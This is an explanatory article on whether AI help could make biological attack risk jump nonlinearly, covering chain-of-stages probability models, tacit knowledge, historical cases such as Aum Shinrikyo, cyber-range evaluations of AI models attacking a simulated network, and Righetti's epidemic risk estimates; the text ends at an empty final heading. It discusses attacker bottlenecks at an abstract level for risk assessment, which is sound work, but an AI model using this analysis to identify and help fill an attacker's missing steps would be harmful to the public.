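# Capability thresholds and nonlinear biological risk from AI assistance

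## What is the argument that biological risk could jump?

Biological risk from AI is the chance that an AI system helps someone carry out an attack with a disease-causing organism or a toxin. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes scientific papers and textbooks. They can explain published biology, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. Medical researchers want that help, and someone planning an attack might too. According to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, every safety framework that a leading AI company had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk.

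Some analysts expect biological risk to change little over many generations of models, then rise steeply when one of them supplies the last thing that attackers lack. This differs from the more intuitive view that risk grows in step with capability, so that a slightly better model is slightly more dangerous. If they are right, a long run of harmless models is little evidence that the next one will be harmless.

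### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A biological attack has several stages, from planning through laboratory work to release, and all of them must succeed.
2. Most people who might want to carry out such an attack cannot complete at least one stage.
3. AI models are filling these gaps one after another.
4. So the model that fills the last gap turns near-certain failure into a real chance of success, and the outcome changes far more than the model's own improvement would suggest.

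Suppose a task has five stages and a person can manage only four. A model that helps with those four changes almost nothing. If a later model, perhaps only a little better overall, helps with the fifth, the person can finish the task.

The least controversial part of the argument is that every stage of an attack must succeed. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) model an attack as six sequential stages and multiply the chances of success at each, so a very low chance at one stage keeps the overall chance low. They make an exception where there are several routes through the same stage, since a person who fails on one route can try another.

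The best available numbers for the claim that most people lack something they would need to start an epidemic are informed guesses. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, looked at individuals and very small groups trying to start an epidemic. He estimated that about 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could do the laboratory work today, along with 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and 0.1% of everyone else in his model.

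The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI is filling the gaps one after another, which is also the most disputed part. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes sceptics retreating from one objection to another. In 2023 they held that a search engine already offered everything a chatbot could. By the end of that year, he writes, models were giving information beyond what a search engine offered for some steps. Sceptics then objected that models could not help with the whole process. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This is one company's interpretation of its own tests, and a tiny chance of success would still be tiny if it doubled. Removing one barrier also does not necessarily mean that the next is about to fall. The first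 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the evidence "limited and contested" and noted that AI help varies across the stages of weapons development.

Amodei adds that considering motive makes the conclusion more worrying. Someone with the skill to cause an epidemic probably has long training, a disciplined character and a career to lose, and such people rarely want to kill at random. The "disturbed loner" who does want to usually lacks the skill. If AI raises the loner's ability to the specialist's level, it would combine will and ability in a way that has hardly existed before. On this view, the number of people with both could start close to zero, so even a modest change in who can finish the task might matter a lot.

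### Uplift, tacit knowledge and end-to-end guidance

*Uplift* is the increase in what a person can achieve with AI help, compared with a stated baseline without it. Anthropic's trials compare people who have Claude with people who have only the internet, while OpenAI's threshold for help to novices uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. The same model can therefore show a large uplift against one baseline and a small one against the other.

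*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "uplift" differently, defining capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. This describes the AI system more than its user, and a model could do very well by this measure while a beginner using it still could not do the laboratory work.

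The beginner would get stuck for lack of *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people gain by doing and by working with others, and that is hard to write down. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, likens laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, trades that people learn by watching someone else and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Anthropic's definition also includes received wisdom, the parts of a procedure that practitioners know but nobody has written down. A model that has read an enormous amount may well have picked up this received wisdom, but it is harder to see how text alone would teach someone manual skill.

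Even that line may be less firm than it seems. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models on virology, offers an explanation for why models do so well on questions meant to probe hands-on knowledge. People may call some knowledge tacit only because no human can hold all the scattered pieces in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can.

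*End-to-end guidance* is AI help that covers a whole procedure and links its stages, as opposed to answers to separate questions. Amodei compares it to a patient technical support worker who stays with a non-technical customer until the computer works, except that the help might last weeks or months. A person who gets only separate answers has to know what to ask next and notice when a mistake at one stage has spoiled the following one, and beginners are bad at both. So a model that gets better at keeping track of a long task, without learning any new biology, might help a beginner more than one that knows many more facts.

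### Three meanings of "threshold"

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which risk is thought to rise steeply, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *policy threshold* is a level of ability, set in a company's safety framework, that triggers safeguards when a model reaches it. A *test cut-off* is the evaluation score that the company takes as a sign that a model has reached the policy threshold. Companies often call their policy thresholds "capability thresholds" too.

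Consider a town behind a river embankment. The river will overflow at a height set by the embankment, whether or not anyone has measured it. Under the town's emergency plan, residents must leave "when the river threatens homes". That wording is vague, so the council orders people out when a gauge on the bridge reads four metres.

These can diverge in several ways. If the embankment has sunk, the streets flood while the gauge still reads 3.7. If the gauge sticks, people leave unnecessarily. And if nobody can read the gauge, a prudent council may order everyone out without knowing how high the water is.

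When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. It described the decision as precautionary, so the protections did not show that risk had jumped. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author on a report from the research organisation RAND, as saying in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra was speaking of what AI can do, so the remark is consistent with companies having applied their written safeguards as a precaution more than a year earlier.

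### Who lacks what

A single capability threshold probably won't apply to all attackers, because different attackers lack different things. Anterola and colleagues sort them into novices with basic scientific training, semi-skilled people at about master's level, expert teams with laboratory access, and state programmes.

Novices lack hands-on skills, the background to judge an answer, and often the knowledge of which question to ask. Isolated answers help them little, so the argument that risk could jump among novices depends almost entirely on AI providing end-to-end guidance. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask precise questions and recognize poor answers.

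**Trained biologists** have the hands-on laboratory skills but may know little outside their specialism. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help them work in neighbouring fields. Trained biologists may also be no better than anyone else at organising an attack, which Götting thinks researchers understand less well than the laboratory work.

Expert teams already have most of what known threats require. AI mainly helps them work faster and more broadly, and it may also help with designs that nobody has made before. Their relative uplift may be small, but a modest gain for a well-equipped team can matter more in absolute terms than a large gain for an amateur.

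Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled actors than about novices. That fits the argument, since a disgruntled postdoctoral researcher has fewer gaps to fill than a random member of the public. But the people nearest the threshold are then those Amodei thinks least likely to want to cross it, and the large numbers of people in his scenario are furthest from it.

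### Why attacks have been rare

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Biological weapons are hard to make and, for most purposes, bad weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim a contagious disease, and a gun or a bomb is cheaper and more predictable. Skill by itself doesn't produce attackers either, since American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet attacks remain rare.

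The best-known failure is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried repeatedly in the early 1990s to attack people with biological agents. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed nobody. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls the cult's biological programme the most extensive yet found outside a government. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in a related field, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

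Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, interviewed former leaders of the cult to find out what went wrong. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the study, stressed that the cult lacked a "hands-on feel" for biological work, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). In chemistry, by contrast, he said that a person with suitable training can follow the recipe. The cult did succeed with chemical weapons, killing 20 people in two nerve-gas attacks.

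But lack of skill was only part of the reason the cult failed. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the cult's founder, and they shelved the programmes several times for fear of the police. Bleek judges that if the cult had solved any one problem, others would still have stopped it.

Aum's failure could support either side. It fits the premise that filling one gap achieves nothing while others remain, and the group might well have made several improvements without visible effect. But it also shows that a rich and determined group can have many gaps at once, and a better chatbot might not have stopped the leaders from deceiving themselves. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and a later group might make fewer mistakes.

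### The rival picture

People who doubt the jump tend to hold one of two views.

On one view, risk rises smoothly. Many of the experts whom Righetti interviewed denied that any single hard step blocks all attempts today, or that removing one would make success certain. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Removing one barrier raises the risk somewhat, and removing several multiplies it. Differences between people make the rise smoother still. If one person lacks laboratory skill, another lacks materials and a third lacks patience, each new model gives a few people the last thing they needed, and total risk rises gradually. It can jump only if many people are held back by the same barrier.

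On the other view, factors that AI does not affect keep the risk limited. Anterola and colleagues point out that very large gains at the stages where information is the obstacle may barely raise the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain hard. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes interviewed by George Mason University (2024), argues that new tools, including AI, require new expertise. Olvera adds that AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so an attacker's reasons for preferring them may not change.

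Amodei thinks the best objection is that a model could be useful for an attack without anyone using it for one, since most disturbed individuals may not have the patience for a project lasting months. He still calls this flimsy protection, because one person with the motive would be enough.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. This case is weaker evidence about biology, because it comes from chemistry, where Danzig thought that recipes suffice. A better reason to doubt this barrier is that it may be temporary. Even the most sceptical experts whom Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually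 make hands-on skill transferable. In that case, hands-on work would be the last remaining barrier, and it would only delay the jump in risk.

Researchers could tell these accounts apart by measuring what share of people finish a whole task with help from each new generation of models, and where the others fail.

- **A jump** would be the better account if that share stayed nearly flat for several generations and then rose sharply, with most earlier failures at the same stage. It would also help the case if linked guidance did far more than the same advice given in pieces.
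- **A smooth rise** would show up as a share that climbs a little with every model, and failures scattered across stages and people.
- **A lasting limit** would mean a flat share even as models' scores on written tests pass those of experts, with people still failing at the hands-on stages.

Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift so far is mainly in digital tasks and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier. This is consistent both with a lasting limit on uplift and with a flat stretch before a jump. The largest laboratory trial they review tested models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's. There are also too few biological attacks on record, fewer than about two dozen, to help much in settling the question. Chan and colleagues want future studies to measure planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, which would at least show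 which of these is holding people back before a model can help them with it.

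## When does a small gain in capability cause a large rise in risk?

Whether filling one gap matters depends on how well the attacker can do everything else. The *chain model*, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage, makes this exact. For a task with five stages,

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where P is the chance of finishing the whole task, and each p is the chance of getting through one stage given that all the earlier ones went well.

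If AI improves only the fifth stage, P rises by the increase in p₅ multiplied by p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. So the value of an improvement at one stage depends on the product of the probabilities at all the others.

A skilled person and a beginner might each have a 0.01 chance of getting through the fifth stage, and an AI model might raise that chance to 0.5 for both.

| | Each of the other four stages | P without AI | P with AI | Ratio | Rise in P |
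|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person | 0.9 | 0.0066 | 0.33 | 50 | 0.32 |
| Beginner | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 50 | 0.000049 |

The model multiplies both people's chances by 50, but the skilled person goes from about one in 150 to one in three, while the beginner goes from one in a million to one in 20,000. The skilled person lacked only the last of the five steps, whereas the beginner lacked all five and still lacks four. A trial that reported only the ratio would show the same result for both people.

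The risk from a single piece of information also depends on who knows it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that a fact can be hazardous if a rogue state knows it but harmless if a potential terrorist does.

### An idea from economics

Economists used this reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because the O-rings malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer modelled a firm whose product requires several tasks, and defined a worker's skill as the share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. The firm's output is then proportional to its workers' skills multiplied together.

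Kremer assumed that workers make mistakes independently of one another and that adding workers cannot make up for a lack of skill. For example, two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

In this model, a firm that already has excellent workers in every other task gains the most from hiring one more, so it bids the most for that person. Similarly, an attacker who lacks only one skill gains the most from AI help with that skill. Small improvements in skill also add up to a large increase in output when they apply to every task. With five tasks, a firm whose workers are 10% better at each one produces about 61% more.

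### Why a product is not yet a jump

Multiplying the stage probabilities does not by itself make risk jump. If AI raised the skilled person's chance of success at the fifth stage, p₅, from 0.01 to 0.5 in 49 equal steps, each step would add 0.0066 to P. A graph of P against p₅ would be a straight line, steeper for the skilled person than for the beginner.

A small gain in capability causes a large rise in risk only when another factor amplifies its effect. The four main candidates are a stage with a near-zero chance of success, several stages improving together, repeated attempts, and many people just below the required skill level.

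A stage with a probability of success near zero has the most room for improvement. Making a stage certain to succeed multiplies P by 1/p, which is a factor of 100 for a stage at 0.01 but only 1.1 for a stage at 0.9. A person's chance of completing such a low-probability stage may also rise unevenly as the help improves. Instructions that omit one essential point may be no more useful to a beginner than no instructions, so a slightly better model that supplies the point could change the stage from almost certain failure to likely success. This jump occurs within a single stage, and P rises by about as much only if the other stages are already likely to succeed.

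When several stages improve together, their gains multiply. Suppose three stages stand at 0.9 and two at 0.1, so P is 0.007. Raising either weak stage to 0.5 adds 0.029 to P. Raising both adds 0.175, three times the sum of the two separate gains. This is one reason to expect end-to-end guidance to increase risk more than help with a single stage.

Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability P, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. The table below shows the combined effect of repeated attempts and simultaneous improvement at several stages, for a person who is equally good at all five.

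| Chance at each stage | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 97% |

The chance at each stage rises by the same amount from row to row, but the last column barely changes at first and then climbs from 5% to 80% within three rows. Steady gains at every stage can therefore produce a rise that is close to a jump.

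This result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, though. Someone who fails twenty times may well fail for the same reason each time, and every attempt costs money and gives the police another chance to notice. Late failures also waste the most work. In a variant of Kremer's model where tasks follow one another, firms put their best workers on the last tasks because a mistake there ruins all the earlier work. The formula probably fits twenty people trying once each better than one person trying twenty times.

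### A chain that researchers have measured

In computer security, researchers can run a whole chain of steps and count how often it succeeds. Anterola and colleagues collect results from AI models that attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
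| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed rose from under two to 16 while full completions stayed at zero. The first full completions came after the average rose by about six more steps. Someone who tracked only full completions would have seen no change for a year and a half and missed the clear warning in the step counts.

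The success rates are uncertain because there were few runs. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, and an earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview found three completions, not six. GPT-4o also had a smaller computing budget than the others. An attack on a network is a favourable case for AI, since every step is digital and little is lost when a run fails. The results show that steady progress can go unseen when a task requires a long chain of steps, but not whether the same would be true of a chain with physical stages.

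### How many people clear the bar

The calculation so far covers only one person. Total risk also depends on how many people can do the task, and AI can raise that number by lowering the skill needed.

Suppose skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If a task requires skill 3 standard deviations above the average, about 0.13% of people can do it. Lowering the requirement to 2 standard deviations raises the share to 2.3%, about 17 times as many people. Lowering it from 1 to 0 raises the share from 16% to 50%, only about three times as many.

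The same gain in capability causes a much larger proportional rise in risk when the task is very hard. The laboratory work seems to be that hard for most of the public. Righetti guesses that 0.1% of people without a relevant degree could do it, which would put the required skill about 3 standard deviations above that group's average.

In absolute terms, though, lowering the bar adds the most people when it is near the average, because that is where people are most concentrated. In a population of a million, lowering the bar from 3 to 2 standard deviations above average lets in about 21,000 more people, and lowering it from 1 to 0 lets in about 341,000. The number of extra attackers would be far smaller in either case, since almost none of these people want to hurt anyone.

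Even the 17-fold rise is gradual. Lowering the bar from 3 to 2.9 standard deviations raises the share of people who clear it by about 38%, and ten steps of that size, each adding a slightly smaller percentage than the last, produce the whole increase. If each model in a series lowered the bar by one step, no single model would look decisive. The share would jump suddenly only if many people were just below the bar, as might happen if thousands with the same degree all lacked the same piece of training.

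### Few strong attackers or many weak ones

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) combine the chain and the distribution of skill to ask who would be behind a biological attack if one happened. Their model runs from an actor's intent to the attack and rests on three assumptions.

- The steps are independent.
- An actor's chance at each step follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for weak actors, rising steeply in the middle and levelling off for strong ones.
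- Actors' power follows a power law, a distribution in which a great many have little and a very few have an enormous amount, much as with wealth.

One study found that the most likely perpetrator would be a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak actors. But when the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

Removing steps from a task raises weak actors' chance of success proportionally more than strong actors', because weak actors are more likely to fail at each step. Suppose a strong actor has a 0.9 chance of completing each step and a weak actor has a 0.3 chance, there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and everyone tries once. With seven steps, the expected number of successes is 0.48 for the strong actor and 0.22 for all the weak actors combined. With five steps, the figures are 0.59 and 2.4. Removing two steps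 therefore takes the weak actors' combined expected successes from about half the strong actor's to about four times as many.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) apply this result to ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. In their judgement, which they admit is subjective, ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in their version of the chain easier. They argue that this in effect shortens the chain.

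That claim is too strong unless success at the easier steps becomes nearly certain. If the weak actor's chance of success rose from 0.3 to 0.5 at four of the seven steps, the chance of finishing would be about eight times higher. Removing those four steps would make it 123 times higher. Qureshi and colleagues more plausibly argue that a tool can matter without affecting the whole chain, because modest improvements at several steps compound.

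Under a power law, halving the required ability multiplies the number of capable actors by the same factor wherever the threshold starts, whereas under a bell curve that factor is larger far out in the tail. Nobody has measured which distribution describes the ability to carry out an attack, so the 17-fold figure illustrates how a steep rise could happen but is a poor basis for a forecast.

### Alternative routes

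A chain joins its stages with "and", but a stage with several routes through it contains an "or". The chance of getting through such a stage is one minus the chance that every route fails:

p(stage) = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

where each r is the chance of success by one route. This has the same form as the formula for repeated attempts.

Suppose AI raises a route's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.5. If it is the only route through a stage, the stage becomes 50 times as likely to succeed. If another route already has a 0.3 chance of working, the stage's chance only about doubles, from 0.31 to 0.65. Improving one route therefore helps most when the other routes are unlikely to work, unlike improving one stage of a chain, which helps most when the other stages are likely to succeed.

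An estimate that overlooks a route therefore understates the risk before AI and overstates how much AI can add. Anterola and colleagues treat two of their six stages as choices between routes, and warn that replacing those choices with a single small probability would understate the attacker's chance of success. AI might also show someone a route they didn't know about. If a stage has a 0.01 chance of success, adding a route with a 0.3 chance makes success at that stage about 30 times more likely. So alternative routes make a jump in risk less likely only for people who already know about them.

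Kremer's rule that numbers cannot replace skill may not hold for every stage of an attack. *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, by the economist Garett Jones, adds a second kind of work to Kremer's model, in which two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent one. If some stages of an attack were like that, a group, unlike a lone attacker, could get through them by adding people, and AI's help there would matter less to the group.

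### Skill that carries over

Someone who is good at one stage is often good at the next. Ignoring this can throw a chain model off badly.

If one person in a hundred is an expert with a 0.9 chance of success at each of five stages, and the other 99 have a 0.1 chance at each, the average chance at each stage is 0.108. Multiplying the five averages gives about 0.000015. The true average chance of finishing all five stages is 0.0059, about 400 times higher, because the same few people tend to succeed at every stage.

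The analyst would also misjudge the effect of AI. Suppose a model raises everyone's chance of success at the fifth stage to 0.9. Multiplying the average success rates for each stage predicts an eightfold rise in the chance of finishing. The true rise is about 1%, because the experts could already do the fifth stage and the others still fail at the first four. The argument for a jump depends on there being people who are capable at every stage but one, and such people are rare when skill at one stage carries over to the others.

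If the model raised the chance of success at each of the five stages to 0.9 for everyone, the average chance of finishing would rise a hundredfold, from 0.0059 to 0.59. A general assistant that helps with planning, troubleshooting and interpretation is more likely to have this kind of effect than a narrow tool, because its help applies across stages, much as an expert's skill does.

Anterola and colleagues deal with the problem by estimating each stage separately for each type of attacker, and by asking for the chance of success given that all earlier stages succeeded. In the example above, that chance rises from 0.108 at the first stage to 0.89 at the fifth, because almost every attacker who reaches the fifth stage is an expert. Multiplying these conditional chances introduces no error, but estimating them is difficult. The experts who supply the estimates must picture an attacker who has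 already got through several stages, and Anterola and colleagues leave open whether the estimates capture this properly.

### Stages that AI does not reach

The chance of finishing, P, can never be higher than the product of the success probabilities of the stages that AI does not improve. If AI made three stages certain and the other two stayed at 0.05 each, P would be one in 400, and only progress on those two could raise it.

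*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) mainly criticised early research on chatbots because it found no study that connected better information with success at later stages of an attack. Getting information is usually an early step, the paper argued, and an attacker also needs materials, equipment and specialist training. It called for analysis of the whole chain of steps. Laboratory trials have since begun to fill that gap, but the models it criticised are long out of date, and so is its conclusion that AI posed no immediate risk.

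In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that one late stage is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than those before it. That stage depends on how an agent behaves in the outside world, which no one can calculate from its design. He compares this to an equation with two unknowns, which mathematical skill can't solve without more data. On this view, AI could make every other stage easy and change the overall risk very little.

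Montague presents his argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he thinks worry most about the many weak actors. But they also concluded that the most likely perpetrator would be powerful and that the hardest step limits people most, so his argument is closer to an extreme case of theirs. He supports his enormous multiplier with reasoning rather than measurements, and it applies only to biological agents that are new to defenders.

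Anterola and colleagues reach a milder version of the same conclusion. Their model multiplies the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm done by a success. For biology, they work out only the structure of the chance of success and assign no values to the other two terms. Of their six stages, they consider planning mainly a matter of information. Physical obstacles or tacit knowledge dominate at three others and limit the overall chance of success.

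AI models already score near the maximum on tests of planning knowledge. Raising one stage's chance of success from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the overall chance by 1.25, and further improvement at that stage is impossible. Very large gains in information might therefore barely raise the overall chance of success.

"Barely" refers to the absolute chance. When P is strictly the product of the stage probabilities, a 50-fold gain at an informational stage multiplies P by 50 however hard the physical stages are, as the beginner's case showed. Whether the resulting rise is negligible depends on the number of attempts and the harm a success would cause. If a success would kill a million people, the beginner's rise of 0.000049 amounts to 49 expected deaths per attempt.

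Anterola and colleagues also doubt that the physical stages will remain obstacles for long. Tools that design biological components and AI systems that run laboratory equipment could turn physical obstacles into informational ones, which AI handles better. Several stages would then improve at once, and the gains would multiply. They want evaluators to watch for sustained improvement at the physical stages, but one of these stages has no direct measure among the tests they reviewed.

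The larger problem is that nobody can check the model against real attacks. Analysts of cybercrime have breach reports and damage estimates, but biological attacks are too rare to produce similar data. Every number therefore has to come from expert judgement, and experts also disagree about the model's structure, including how far one route can replace another.

Evaluators can use this structure to decide where to look. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that a model would cross if its help multiplied the overall chance of success by an agreed figure, perhaps two, even in pessimistic simulations. The improvement would have to come mainly from the three stages that keep the overall chance low, so another record score on a planning test would not count. They cannot apply the threshold yet because no one has published estimates of AI's effect on those stages.

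## How large a rise do risk estimates predict?

Anterola and colleagues gave no values for how often people attempt an attack or how many people a successful one would kill. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimated both in a 2025 model of individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic with a known virus. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

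### The numbers behind the estimate

Righetti's chain model starts with the number of people and ends with the number of deaths. He runs it separately for three groups and adds up the results. In the table, an arrow marks a value that changes once AI can coach people.

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Degree in science or engineering | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
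| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who could manage the rest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For every group, he gives a release a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, and assumes that an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. (His summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught. His derivation treats it as the share who succeed, and only that reading comes close to his totals.)

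Some of these numbers rest on good data. Righetti estimated the size of each group by scaling up American statistics on degrees and wealth to the whole world. He based his estimate of deaths on past natural epidemics, though it depends heavily on the very worst ones. Most of the averages he considered are between 1 and 4.5 million deaths, but they fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million.

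The share who could do the laboratory work is much less certain. Some of the experts he interviewed thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. His figure also allows for people giving up. He estimates from past plots and a survey that the number who persist roughly halves each time the effort required doubles. Of 100 people who put in a month, about 32 would last three months and 8 would last a year.

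This roughly quantifies Amodei's point that most disturbed individuals lack patience, and suggests that AI might get around that barrier by shortening the work. If a model cut the time a beginner needed from a year to three months, four times as many would stay long enough to finish. Righetti concludes that AI would make a large difference among novices only if it let them succeed within about three to six months.

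For the rest of the attack, he looked at records of earlier attempts. In one database, 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological agent succeeded. He set his own figures somewhat higher, because anyone who had already managed the laboratory work would be unusually capable.

Hardly any data exist on how many people would try. Righetti looked for past attackers with scientific training who might have chosen a contagious virus if they could have made one, and found about two in 30 years, or 0.01 per million people per year. He got a rate ten times higher from known attempts to assassinate American presidents. For science and engineering graduates, he uses a figure between the two, 0.03. His estimate of a 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and he withholds some of the details for security reasons, so outsiders can't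 fully check it.

### The results

Righetti defines the AI scenario by two findings. In a laboratory trial, AI would have to increase by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who complete the work within three months. A panel of national security judges would also have to rate graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The bracketed ranges are 90% ranges from his simulations.

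| | Without AI coaching | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would go from 1.5% to almost 10%.

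Righetti estimates that AI raises the number of capable people elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because he thinks the newcomers are less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack. On his central values, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI and about a fifth with it. Sandberg and Nelson found the same shift towards weaker attackers when the number of necessary steps falls.

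The figures for deaths are the medians of his simulated results. The average is higher because a few simulations turn out far worse than the rest. If the results roughly follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the width of the ranges implies an average about four times the median. The average is the better figure for deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

Righetti also considered AI that helps people find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance then rises only a little, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000, mostly because he assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many people. So expected harm can jump without a jump in the number of attacks.

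Eleven reviewers then put their own numbers into the model. Six were subject experts and five were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The experts alone predicted a smaller rise in the yearly chance, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Reviewers disagreed so much that in several cases their 90% ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. They had also read a draft containing Righetti's figures, so their medians, though close to his figures, support them only weakly.

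### Where the sevenfold rise comes from

For each group, Righetti multiplies the number of people by the share who could do the laboratory work, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises linearly with that share. Going from 1% to 2% adds as much risk as going from 10% to 11%. His estimate rises sevenfold because he assumes a large gain in ability and a greater willingness to try.

A gain one tenth as large would raise the share from 1% to 2% among graduates, from 20% to 22% among people with doctorates and from 0.1% to 0.19% among everyone else. The table below shows the yearly chance recalculated from his central values. The results differ slightly from the published ones, which come from simulations.

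| Gain in laboratory success | Willingness to try | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 0.16% |
| One tenth | Unchanged | 0.21% |
| One tenth | One tenth of the assumed rise | 0.22% |
| Full | Unchanged | 0.69% |
| Full | Full assumed rise | 1.14% |

If willingness to try stays the same, a tenth of the gain in ability produces a tenth of the rise in risk. If willingness increases along with ability, the full gain adds about 16 times as much risk as a tenth of it, because the model multiplies the two. This multiplication is the model's only source of nonlinearity, and its effect is mild.

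Nearly half of the total rise depends on the assumption that more people would try. Righetti reasons that people are more likely to make an attempt if they know AI has greatly improved their odds. That is plausible, but a laboratory trial couldn't test it. The coaching in planning changes none of the numbers, because he assumes its benefit is roughly offset by the lower ability of the extra people who now get through the laboratory work.

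These estimates don't show whether risk would jump as AI improves. Righetti calculates risk from the share of people who succeed, but that share could itself jump as AI improves. Several generations of AI might leave the share of graduates who succeed at 1% before the next raised it to 11%. The yearly risk would then jump sevenfold, even though Righetti's model is linear. If each generation instead added one percentage point, the same rise would be gradual.

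*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that a formula linking an AI's capabilities directly to risk would be desirable, but that the links are too complex for one. It proposes asking experts to estimate each number in a risk model at several levels of capability, much as the nuclear power industry relies on expert judgement. Because this produces estimates at only a handful of levels, it can't distinguish a sudden jump between two levels from a steady climb.

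### What forecasters expect

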